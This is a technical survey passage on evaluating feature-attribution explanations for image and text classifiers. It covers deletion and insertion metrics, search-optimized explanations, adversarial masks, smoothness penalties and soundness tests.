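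In an artificial setting, the model's design can settle the choice of reference colour. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set the weights of a 17-layer image network by hand so that it counts the pixels of certain colours and reports the most common one. Every picture has coloured patches on a background with the RGB value (20, 20, 20), which the network ignores. Because they built the network, they know which pixels matter, and they scored each heat map by how well it matched those pixels, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with black, (0, 0, 0), as the reference and passed with the true background colour, although a person could barely tell the two colours apart. The network was not designed to handle black. With the true background colour as the reference, replacing a background pixel changes nothing, so both methods give that pixel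 exactly zero.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how well the usual tests, deletion and insertion, recover the correct ranking of attribution methods. The correlation with the ranking by known pixels was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. Some disagreement is likely even with a suitable operator, because the comparison with known pixels uses the amount of attribution each pixel receives, while deletion and insertion use only the order. But that difference applied to both versions of the network, so it doesn't explain the fall.

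## Explanations found by optimizing the score

If a deletion or insertion score measures the quality of an explanation, we could search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah tried this on text with beam search, which builds a removal order one word at a time and keeps several unfinished orders at each step.

### Building an order word by word

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "great cast, superb script" a 0.96 probability of being positive. To search for the deletion order with the lowest deletion score, we keep two unfinished orders at each step.

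1. Try each word as the first to go. The output falls to 0.90 without "cast", 0.93 without "great", 0.94 without "superb" and 0.95 without "script". Keep "cast" and "great".
2. Extend both by each remaining word and add up the outputs so far. Deleting "great" and then "superb" leaves "cast script" at 0.55, a total of 1.48. The best continuation of "cast" is also "superb", which leaves "great script" at 0.88, a total of 1.78. The other four totals lie between 1.79 and 1.83, so keep these two.
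3. Extend again. After "great" and "superb", deleting "cast" leaves "script" at 0.52 (total 2.00), and deleting "script" leaves "cast" at 0.54 (total 2.02). The best extension of the other order totals 2.30, so drop it.
4. Delete the last word. The empty string gets 0.50, so the totals are 2.50 and 2.52, and the winning order is "great", "superb", "cast", "script".

The deletion score is 0.692 when the original sentence is included. A search that kept only one order would have started by deleting "cast" and ended at 0.752. Either adjective alone is enough for a positive classification, so deleting one appears unhelpful until the other is deleted too.

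Two properties of the metric make this search possible. Zhou and Shah call a metric value-agnostic if it depends only on how an explanation ranks the words and not on the size of the attributions. A sentence of $L$ words then has at most $L!$ different scores. They call a metric additive if it has the form

$$m(x,e)=\sum_{l=0}^{L} h(x, e^{(l)})$$

where $e^{(l)}$ contains only the $l$ top-ranked words of explanation $e$. Because each term needs only the top of the ranking, the search can compare orders before they are complete. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have both properties. For a value-agnostic metric that is not additive, they suggest simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a complete order.

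The sentences in their dataset average 19 words, which allows about 120 quadrillion orders. A beam search that keeps 100 orders scores fewer than 16,000 unfinished ones but may discard the start of the best order. They are right that trying every order is impossible at this length, but the classifier's output depends only on which words are missing, and 19 words have only 524,288 subsets. Once the classifier has processed every subset, a shortest-path calculation gives the exact optimum. Longer sentences would still need an approximate search.

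### Results with RoBERTa, and Goodhart's law

Zhou and Shah searched for the order with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over every number of words. With the RoBERTa classifier and the SST film reviews, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME, the best of the usual methods. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.020, against 0.033 for LIME. The search kept 100 orders and took 4.37 seconds per sentence, against 4.75 for LIME. A search that kept a single order took 0.38 seconds and still reached a comprehensiveness of 0.717.

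A better value on the target is expected because the search optimized it. The usual objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize it. Here the search might find orders that suit the formula or the classifier's quirks but explain nothing. Zhou and Shah ran several tests for this.

Zhou and Shah first scored the same explanations on four metrics that the search had not optimized. Deleting the top-ranked word changed the predicted class in 25.0% of sentences, close to occlusion's maximum of 26.4%. The class changed after 25.2% of the words were deleted, the best result, with LIME second at 28.1%. The correlation with the drops from deleting single words was 0.438, below LIME's 0.527. The fourth metric measures whether the output rises steadily as words are restored, least important first. The search scored 0.423 on it, but a random order scored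 highest, at 0.599. Zhou and Shah attribute this to the metric, because a good ranking puts words that count against the prediction at the bottom. Those words are restored first, so the output falls before it rises.

These tests are not very independent. The share of words deleted before the class changes is computed from the same sequence of inputs that the search optimized. All six metrics also delete words rather than replace them, so the study did not test whether the explanations keep their lead under another removal operator. Such a lead can disappear, since input marginalization went from first to last when the test deleted words instead of replacing them. Rescoring the finished rankings with mask tokens or BERT's suggestions in place of the deleted words would check this without a new search.

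In another test, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings. A word may rank high because deleting it confuses the classifier in one particular partial sentence. If the search relied on many such accidents, a slightly different order should score much worse. At the highest noise level, a standard deviation of four ranks, two neighbouring words swap places about 43% of the time. The comprehensiveness of the search's explanations fell slightly faster than the other methods' but remained the highest. This is good evidence against accidents tied to one exact order. The test would not detect a word whose deletion confuses the classifier in almost any context, because that effect remains when the order changes.

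Human ratings of how positive each word is also agreed more closely with the search's attributions than with those of any other method except LIME. However, this test assumes that the classifier relies on words people consider positive or negative.

### Recovering planted words

Zhou and Shah's most independent check used words they knew to be important. They gave each review a random label, marked the text to match the label, and retrained the classifier, which could then beat chance only by using the marks. A mark was an inserted word, an inserted sentence, or a set of replacements such as "a" for one label and "the" for the other. They marked both classes in some versions and only one in others. For a text with $k$ marked words, precision was the share of the $k$ top-ranked words that were marked.

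| Mark | Classes marked | Beam search | LIME | Shapley values | Occlusion | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Inserted word | One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Inserted sentence | Both | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Inserted sentence | One | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Replaced words | Both | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
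| Replaced words | One | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Beam search has a clear lead only when one class is marked with a sentence. Deleting that sentence turns the review into a typical example of the other class, so the deletion scores high on comprehensiveness. When both classes are marked, deleting one mark does not insert the other, and the lead disappears. Averaged over the six rows, beam search and LIME both have a precision of 0.79, so beam search's higher comprehensiveness did not make it better or worse on average at finding the words that mattered.

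### Search and out-of-distribution text

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) had already compared search with LIME, using BERT classifiers on six text datasets. The searches looked for a separate set of words at each size from 5% to 50% of the text, so the sets did not have to come from a single ranking of the words. The removal operator changes the attention mask so that the remaining words cannot attend to the removed ones, without changing any word's position. LIME and the searches used the same operator as the evaluation, and each method was allowed about 1,000 passes through the classifier per explanation.

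Of the four new search methods, parallel local search did best. It starts from ten random sets and at each step proposes a new one, usually by swapping a kept word for a removed one, which it accepts only if the score improves. The other three methods respectively follow gradients, use gradients to predict good swaps, and try sets in an order suggested by LIME. The baseline, random search, draws sets at random and keeps the one with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, which shows how much a method can gain by using the metric itself to choose among many candidates.

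Exhaustive search was feasible on the 500 shortest SST-2 sentences, where it reached a comprehensiveness of 56.29 percentage points, compared with 56.28 for local search, 56.11 for random search and 52.42 for LIME. The gain over LIME is about 4 points, compared with the 6 points that Zhou and Shah found on longer SST sentences with another model and operator.

Hase and colleagues are concerned more with the inputs the search uses than with the search itself. An explanation based on unfamiliar inputs can reflect the model's initial weights and training settings, when people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. In their example, a BERT classifier learns the sentiment of single words, and the explanation method then replaces the word with a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training data.

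Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a copy of each text to the training set with random words removed and the label unchanged. Test accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average. The table compares comprehensiveness, in points, for ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained this way.

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary | Random search, ordinary | Local search, ordinary | LIME, counterfactual | Random search, counterfactual | Local search, counterfactual |
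|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
| SNLI | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 22.1 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 | 28.6 | 22.2 | 27.0 |

Every score drops. Hase and colleagues conclude that the metrics are easier to optimize on out-of-distribution inputs, because it is easier to find words whose removal pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. The scores may also drop because a classifier trained on incomplete texts can make better use of the remaining words, so it may keep its prediction even when the explanation is right.

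Local search's lead over LIME is more informative, since both methods explain the same classifier. The lead shrinks on five of the six datasets, and its average falls from 7.2 to 5.2 points. Some of the benefit of searching may therefore have come from unfamiliar inputs, but most of it remained. The estimate is rough because several scores have confidence intervals of at least 3 points on either side.

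Zhou and Shah's experiment is more exposed to this problem because it used an ordinary classifier and literal deletion. In tests by Hase and colleagues with RoBERTa on SST-2, literal deletion reduced accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did. The problem also affects comparisons between models. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) made a BERT classifier detect film reviews with missing words and classify them differently. This raised its comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its predictions or explanations for the original reviews.

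A search can also find the true optimum and still give an unhelpful explanation. Hase and colleagues discuss a critic's example of a model that counts digits to decide whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", so a search for a small sufficient set could return one digit even though the model counted all of them. They reply that the objective is at fault. Finding every digit the model used would require defining "used" and searching for that.

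### Optimal deletion orders as a check on test settings

In *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, Wang and Wang (2024) optimized deletion orders for image classifiers to learn what the deletion test rewards. They argue that comparing test settings by how they rank existing methods is circular, because the test is supposed to judge those methods. The best possible order, by contrast, depends only on the model, the image and the test.

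Their framework, TRACE, divides a photograph into square patches, usually 49, and uses simulated annealing to search for the patch order with the best score. It repeatedly swaps two patches and keeps the swap if the score improves. Early on, it also accepts some swaps that worsen the score, to avoid getting stuck at an order that no single swap improves. They prove that finding the best most-relevant-first order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the number of patches grows.

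To test how close annealing came to the optimum, they used a ResNet-18 with 16 patches. For each number of deleted patches, they found the set whose deletion lowers the output most. These sets need not fit into a single order, so together they give a bound that no order can beat. The annealed orders almost reached it. Finding the bound requires evaluating all 65,536 subsets, which is also enough to calculate the exact optimum by the shortest-path method. With 49 patches, there are too many subsets to make this check.

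The optimized orders had symmetric scores 1.7 to 2.7 times as high as the best of eight attribution methods, across six networks and three reference values. Existing methods are therefore far from the best achievable score, though Wang and Wang end by asking whether the optimum is "the desired explanation".

One of their three lessons about test settings is to remove patches instead of pixels. When they deleted random parts of photographs, smaller patches lowered the classifier's output faster than larger ones covering the same total area. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, because random deletion should remove the same amount of evidence whatever the patch size. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since many small holes damage every part of the object, while a few large ones may miss it.

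These results are also a reason not to use most-relevant-first removal on its own. An order optimized for least-relevant-first removal also did well on the most-relevant-first test. But an order optimized for most-relevant-first removal did badly on the least-relevant-first test, because the output still fell quickly when the patches it ranked last were deleted first. The most-relevant-first optimization had apparently found deletions that disrupt the network, and its ranking gave little information about which patches the network could do without. Wang and Wang therefore prefer the difference between the two scores, with least-relevant-first removal alone as their second choice. They tested only black, the mean colour and blur as replacements, so this may not hold for diffusion inpainting. Blücher and colleagues found that most-relevant-first removal was the more informative test with that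 method.

Their third lesson, that the reference value hardly matters for large patches, has weaker support. On ResNet-18, the best achievable score was 31.7 with black, 32.5 with the mean colour and 33.8 with blur, but similar best scores don't mean that the same order is best for each reference. The eight existing methods keep the same ranking under all three references on ResNet-18. On AlexNet, however, changing from black to the mean colour moves RISE from fifth place to first and Information Bottleneck Attribution, which limits how much information passes through the network, from first to fifth. The scores are close, so the methods may be nearly tied, but a reader looking for the best one would still choose differently depending on the reference.

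### Learning reference values and keeping the best map

*BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2025) adapts the attribution method to each metric. BEE is a variant of integrated gradients that works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. It draws its reference at random from five types: a noisy version of the layer's own values, uniform noise, a blurred version, a constant, or the layer's values for training images.

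BEE learns which type of reference to draw for a given image and metric by training on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, it predicts which type will do best, draws a reference of that type, computes a heat map and scores it on the metric. The higher the score ranks among earlier ones, the more likely BEE is to count the draw as a success and favour that type in future. The predictions include some randomness so that it also tries other types. The most successful type varied by metric on a ResNet-101: uniform noise produced the best map for 51% of images on deletion, while the noisy version of the layer's values did so most often on insertion, for 41%.

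For a new image, BEE draws eight references, computes a heat map from each, scores the maps on the metric and keeps the best. With ResNet-101, it had a deletion score of 11.19 (in percent, lower is better), against 13.18 for the best competing method, and an insertion score of 51.15 (higher is better), against 48.14. With ViT-B, a vision transformer, the scores were 10.94 against 12.89 on deletion and 51.13 against 49.31 on insertion. An optional version that continues learning on the new image did slightly better.

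These gains come both from learning which references to draw and from choosing the best map afterwards. The table shows the results that help separate these two effects, all for the ResNet-101.

| Version | Maps to choose from | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on the same layer, no sampling | 1 | 13.72 | 47.53 |
| Learned mixture that ignores the image | 8 | 11.56 | 50.19 |
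| BEE | 4 | 12.12 | 50.66 |
| BEE | 8 | 11.19 | 51.15 |
| BEE | 16 | 10.36 | 51.79 |
| BEE | 32 | 9.81 | 52.63 |
| BEE | 64 | 8.47 | 53.12 |

Adapting the mixture to the image improves the deletion score by only 0.37. Choosing from 64 maps instead of 8, with the same model, method and learned mixture, improves it by 2.72, which is more than BEE's lead over the best competitor. Barkan and colleagues also tried drawing the five types with equal probability and keeping the best map. They report that this did significantly worse than the learned mixture, so learning makes the search more efficient, but they give the results only as curves. They do not report results for a single draw from the learned mixture with no selection.

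We can estimate that case roughly by assuming that the scores of the candidate maps follow a normal distribution. The best of 4 maps should then be about 1.0 standard deviations better than the average map, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Fitting the BEE rows to this pattern suggests that a single draw would average about 15 on deletion, which is worse than the version without sampling, and about 48.5 on insertion, which is about a point better. By this estimate, selection accounts for all of the gain over that version on deletion and most of it on insertion.

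BEE's scores therefore show that a small pool of candidates contains a map that does very well on the metric. Because BEE selects the map using that same metric, the scores are not an independent measure of the map's quality. BEE also reports the best of eight attempts at each image, while the competing methods get only one. It repeats the learning and selection for each metric, so the map with the good deletion score may differ from the one with the good insertion score.

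An evaluator could get independent evidence by choosing the map by its deletion score with black pixels and then scoring it with another operator or another kind of test. Barkan and colleagues say the trends were the same when they filled the removed pixels with something other than black, but they give no figures and do not say whether BEE also used the new filler to choose its maps.

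## When an optimized mask attacks the model

The searches in the previous section removed whole words or square patches. The explanation in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) is a mask that can fade each part of a photograph by any amount, which gives the optimizer far more freedom. Gradient descent adjusts the mask until the classifier no longer recognizes the object. The mask may cover the object, but it may also form a pattern that disrupts the classifier while leaving the object in plain view.

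### The mask objective

The mask $m$ gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A pixel with the value 1 stays as it is, a pixel with the value 0 gets the removal operator's replacement, and values in between mix the two. Let $\Phi(x; m)$ be the masked photograph and $f_c$ the output for class $c$. The optimizer looks for

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

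The second term is small when the mask has destroyed the prediction. The first term measures how much the mask removes by adding up $1 - m$ over all pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Without this term, the optimizer could remove the whole picture. If $\lambda$ is 0.0001 and the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, removing everything adds a penalty of about 5. Since a probability can fall by at most 1, removing more than about a fifth of the picture is always worse than removing nothing.

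Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In their preservation game, the optimizer looks for the smallest region that keeps the output high. They tried three operators: fading to an average colour, mixing in noise, and blurring. (Their printed formula for blur gives the strongest blur to pixels with $m = 1$, which are the ones to keep. It should use $1 - m$.)

### A pole, a cup and a tabby cat

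GoogLeNet, an image classifier, recognized a pole in a photograph with high confidence. The mask optimized with the average-colour operator left the pole unchanged but added sharp-edged shapes to the sky behind it, and GoogLeNet then misclassified the photograph. In a photograph of a cup, a mask optimized with all three operators added swirls along the rim.

The mask can also be nearly invisible. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". After an adversarial mask is applied, a person can hardly see any change, but the classifier no longer recognizes the cat. Such a mask is useless as a heat map because it doesn't show which parts of the cat mattered.

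We can compare these masks with ordinary adversarial examples, in which an attacker adds a small pattern $\delta$ to an image to change the prediction. If the operator fades each pixel toward a reference value $r_i$, the masked pixel is

$$x_i + (1 - m_i)(r_i - x_i)$$

so the mask adds the pattern $\delta_i = (1 - m_i)(r_i - x_i)$. An attacker can usually move a pixel in any direction, while a mask can only move it toward its reference value. This may explain why the shapes appeared in the sky. A bright sky pixel is far from the average colour, so a mask can darken it and draw edges on a plain background. With blur, the replacement for a clear-sky pixel is almost the same as the original, which leaves the mask nothing to draw with. Fong and Vedaldi did find that the average-colour and noise operators produced artifacts more easily than blur.

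### Why a search over words has less room

Beam search has to run the classifier without a set of words to measure the effect of deleting them. A full-resolution mask for a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 adjustable values, and a single backward pass estimates how a small change in each would affect the output. The optimizer can therefore combine many tiny effects. If slightly fading one pixel lowers the output by 0.00004, fading 25,000 such pixels could lower it by about 1. Small effects have less room to add up when words are deleted, because each deletion is a large change and a sentence has few words.

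Partly faded pixels add another problem. *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) compares them to a person half-blended into a photograph of a hallway, whom a viewer would see as a ghost rather than half a person. To reduce this blending, the method pushes the mask values closer to 0 or 1 after each optimization step.

Deleting words can also mislead a classifier. But when Zhou and Shah added noise to their optimized word orders, the orders still outscored the alternatives, which we wouldn't expect from a finely tuned attack. A deletion score depends only on the ranking, so a faint adversarial mask scores well only if fully replacing its top-ranked pixels also disrupts the network.

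### Remedies and what they assume

Fong and Vedaldi revised their objective to

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau); m))\big]$$

The new middle term is a smoothness penalty, usually called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values. The last term averages the output over random shifts $\tau$ of a few pixels between the photograph and the mask, so a pattern that works in only one exact position doesn't help. The revised method also switches to blur and optimizes a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, which is enlarged and smoothed before it is applied.

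The smoothness penalty is based on the assumption that real evidence comes in connected regions and that attacks need strong contrasts. It has little effect on faint patterns. With the weights that Fong and Vedaldi list ($\lambda_1 = 0.0001$, $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$), the two penalties total about 0.06 for a full-resolution mask whose values alternate between 1 and 0.98 from pixel to pixel. Destroying a confident prediction lowers the objective by almost 1, which far outweighs them. If the values alternate between 1 and 0, the penalties total about 1,000. The mask that drew shapes in the sky was optimized with these same weights, so the penalty didn't prevent that failure either.

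A coarse mask can't represent a pixel-by-pixel pattern, but it also can't follow thin objects, and it relies on the evidence being at least as large as a cell. Blurring relies on the blurred picture having lost the evidence, which Dabkowski and Gal doubt for scenes such as seashores and mountains, where broad areas of colour already provide a lot of information.

Dabkowski and Gal randomly varied what replaced the masked pixels during optimization, using a blurred copy of the photograph half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. This works against attacks that depend on one kind of replacement. They also trained a network on 250,000 photographs to produce masks directly. The network has to find rules that work for many photographs, so tricks specific to one are harder to learn. They concede that it could still learn adversarial masks in theory.

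RISE averages over many masks, relying on accidental effects to differ from mask to mask while real evidence recurs. Sagemüller and Verdier point out that averaging dilutes adversarial effects but does not prevent them, and that each mask must still be smooth, or the average looks like noise.

More smoothing can make an explanation worse. Sagemüller and Verdier optimize a whole deletion curve at once, as a sequence of masks that each remove a little more than the last. With too much smoothing, the explanation for a photograph of a dog moved into a corner of the picture, where a blob is penalized less because less of its edge is inside the frame, and the mask's peak was in front of the dog's nose.

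They suggest a way to choose the amount of smoothing. On a ResNet-50 and 100 COCO photographs, little smoothing produced a separate cluster of explanations with very high scores, which they take to be adversarial. The cluster disappeared when the smoothing filter reached 5 pixels, and the heat maps pointed to the labelled object best at 7 pixels. The agreement between these results is encouraging but indirect evidence, since a classifier may rely on something outside the object.

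### Very good deletion with poor insertion

Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, measured how a mask's resolution affects its scores. Their method, I-GOS, keeps the mask objective but replaces the ordinary gradient of the output with integrated gradients, computed between the current mask and one that removes everything. The output is known to be low for a fully masked image, so this direction is less likely to lead the optimizer into a poor local solution.

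They ran the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a VGG19 classifier and used a strongly blurred photograph as the replacement in both tests. The table includes Excitation BP, which passes the output back through the network and doesn't optimize a mask.

| Mask resolution | 2017 mask method, deletion | 2017 mask method, insertion | I-GOS, deletion | I-GOS, insertion | Excitation BP, deletion | Excitation BP, insertion |
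|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.204 | 0.473 |
| 112 × 112 | 0.073 | 0.438 | 0.061 | 0.515 | 0.205 | 0.497 |
| 28 × 28 | 0.106 | 0.534 | 0.090 | 0.570 | 0.220 | 0.526 |
| 14 × 14 | 0.175 | 0.565 | 0.121 | 0.639 | 0.233 | 0.545 |

As the 2017 method's masks get coarser, its deletion score gets worse and its insertion score gets better. At full resolution, its deletion score is far better than Excitation BP's, but its insertion score is worse. Qi and colleagues read this combination as a sign of adversarial masks. Pixels whose removal disrupts the network need not show much of the object, so the network has little to recognize when the insertion test reveals them on a blurred background.

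The trend across resolutions overstates the problem. Qi and colleagues note that coarse masks get higher insertion scores because each step reveals a larger connected piece of the photograph. Excitation BP, which doesn't optimize a mask, gains 0.072 between the finest and the coarsest mask, and the 2017 method gains 0.149. The larger pieces could therefore account for about half of the 2017 method's gain.

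A comparison at a fixed resolution avoids this difficulty. When Qi and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty from I-GOS at 224 by 224, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, while the insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371. At 28 by 28, the insertion score fell only from 0.570 to 0.518. This is good evidence that the penalty prevents masks that disrupt the network without covering the evidence it uses, and that it matters most for fine masks.

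I-GOS also adds random noise to the photograph while computing the gradients. Without the noise, insertion at full resolution fell to 0.419, which Qi and colleagues again attribute to adversarial masks. But deletion also worsened, to 0.056, when an attack should have improved it, so the noise probably helps the optimizer find better masks in general.

### Why the pattern is not proof

Even a ranking that nobody optimized can have this pattern. In the same comparison, plain integrated gradients had a deletion score of 0.066 and an insertion score of 0.255, the lowest of all the methods. The mountain dog photograph is a similar case, and integrated gradients chose its top pixels too. Samek and colleagues call the altered photograph an adversarial example because the method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern it relied on. In their tests, the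 output fell fastest at the start with integrated gradients and then levelled off, while it fell more steadily with occlusion and LRP.

Real evidence can produce the same scores if the network's output depends on several parts being present together. For example, the model $f = x_1 x_2$ uses both features and nothing else. Let both inputs equal 1 and the reference be 0. Removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, which gives the best possible deletion score. Restoring either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so the insertion score is the worst possible.

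The two cases can be hard to tell apart, as with a photograph of a daddy longlegs. I-GOS with noise highlighted the whole length of the legs. Without noise, it highlighted less of them and got a worse insertion score. Qi and colleagues suggest that breaking each leg may have been enough to lower the network's confidence. If the network relies on long unbroken legs, a mask that breaks them marks only a small part of what the network uses.

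*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the group that developed I-GOS, reports that I-GOS tends to find such masks, especially at high resolutions. Its successor, iGOS++, therefore optimizes insertion as well as deletion. Insertion scores rose from 59% to 72% at both 28 by 28 and 224 by 224 resolution. Because iGOS++ optimizes insertion, these scores are not an independent check on its masks.

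### Whether an artifact can be an explanation

Some researchers object to treating artifacts as mistakes, because the network does respond to the shapes in the sky. If we throw out a mask because it looks strange, we may be replacing the network's criteria with our own. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, observe that "artifact" has no meaning if an evaluation considers only the model and its data. Even Fong and Vedaldi grant that artifacts tell us about part of the network's behaviour, though they want to describe how it behaves on normal photographs.

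The objection is correct about the network, but the explanation still fails. The original sky had no shapes in it, so the network can't have used them to recognize the pole. The mask shows which small change would destroy the prediction, which is useful for testing the network's security but reveals very little about why it recognized the pole.

This reply works only when the mask creates the pattern. A strange cue may also be present in the original picture. Some iGOS++ heat maps for a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays highlighted printed characters at the edge of the image. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the network still detected COVID-19 in some images when only the character remained sharp and the chest was blurred. Removing the characters from the data made classifiers generalize much better. Anyone who judged the heat maps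 by whether they looked medically sensible would have missed the fault.

### Masks that prove the wrong label

Gupta and colleagues look for a test that doesn't depend on what people find strange. If a mask is supposed to prove that the network recognizes a ship, we can test the method by optimizing a mask for "cat" on the same image. On a CIFAR-10 image of a ship, their network gave "cat" a probability of at most 0.00001. A mask optimized for "cat" raised the insertion score for that class to about 0.18. For an image of a bird, a mask optimized for "frog" reached 0.71. Both masks were optimized with a smoothness penalty and left only original pixels and grey in the image.

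They borrow two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove a false one. Let $f(x, a)$ be the probability that the network gives label $a$, and $g(x, a, m)$ the insertion score for that label with a mask $m$ made for it. The method is $\alpha$-complete on this image and label if

$$g(x, a, m) \ge \alpha f(x, a)$$

and $\beta$-sound if

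$$g(x, a, m) \le \tfrac{1}{\beta} f(x, a)$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ should be close to 1, so that each label's mask is about as convincing as the network's own probability.

In one photograph, the network gives "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weak smoothness penalty, the method's masks for these labels have insertion scores of 0.70 and 0.29. The "desk" mask is fully complete, but the "desktop computer" mask scores more than twice the network's original probability for that label, which gives a soundness of 0.44. A penalty ten times as strong lowers the scores to 0.65 and 0.15, which reduces completeness for "desk" to 0.97 and raises soundness for "desktop computer" to 0.89.

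The same trade-off appeared with a ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each figure is an average over photographs, using the worst label for each one.

| Masks | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, at full resolution | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Same, with a tenth of the smoothness penalty | 0.87 | 0.65 |
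| Fong and Vedaldi's method | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random map | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Coarser and smoother masks are therefore useful for more than looking better to people. They reduce completeness only slightly and make it much harder to produce a convincing mask for a wrong label. A random map has fairly high soundness because it isn't convincing for any label, so neither soundness nor completeness is very informative alone. A method can also get good soundness by returning the same mask for every label. Gupta and colleagues found that an older method did this, and when they changed their own method to do the same, its soundness rose sharply.

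Poor soundness can arise even when the model behaves normally. Suppose a linear model adds contributions of 4, 3, −2 and −1 and chooses the positive class because the total is 4. If we show only the last two features, the total is −3 and the model chooses the negative class. This happens because the mask kept only the evidence for that class, not because of an artifact. Gupta and colleagues prove that a smoothness constraint helps even for linear models. If we shuffle the features and allow the mask to show only a long enough unbroken run of them, then with high probability some run supports the model's own class and none supports the other.

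### Fifty-one pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, make the strongest case that evidence can be real even when it looks nonsensical. They look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence above a threshold when they replace all other pixels with the average colour. To find it, they repeatedly remove the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. The pixels that last longest form the subset.

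They kept 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of 1,024. They then tested the original classifiers on these images and trained new classifiers on them. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Classifier and images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| Trained on full images, tested on selected pixels | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
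| Trained on full images, tested on random pixels | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Trained and tested on selected pixels | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| Trained and tested on random pixels | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

Four people shown only 5% of the pixels classified 100 of the images with 19.2% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the original network on full images. The selected pixels often lay outside the object; for a pizza, they traced the plate and the table.

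Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and distinguish it from adversarial examples because the kept pixels are unaltered. They infer from the retraining result that the pixels carry real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset. In their view, a faithful explanation of such a classifier should look like nonsense.

The positions of the kept pixels could also explain the retraining result. The procedure chooses these pixels to preserve the class that the original network predicted, so their positions may reveal that class. A new classifier could learn to use the positions and ignore the colours, and it would then be about as accurate as the original network, which matches the table. The comparison with random pixels doesn't rule this out, because random positions carry no information about the class. Gupta and colleagues give the same warning about masked images in general.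 Training a classifier on the positions alone, with every kept pixel painted the same colour, would measure how much the positions reveal.

The subsets also depend heavily on the network that produced them. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different starting point, reached 25.8% on them. A ResNet20 reached 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues suggest that each network has learned different patterns from the same data. Each network may also react in its own way to an image that is 95% blank. Classifiers trained on subsets from another architecture did well in all six combinations, but this could reflect either a real pattern or pixel positions that reveal the class.

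Some of the strangeness came from how the search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels, which made the ResNet20 subsets cluster along the bottom edge of the image.

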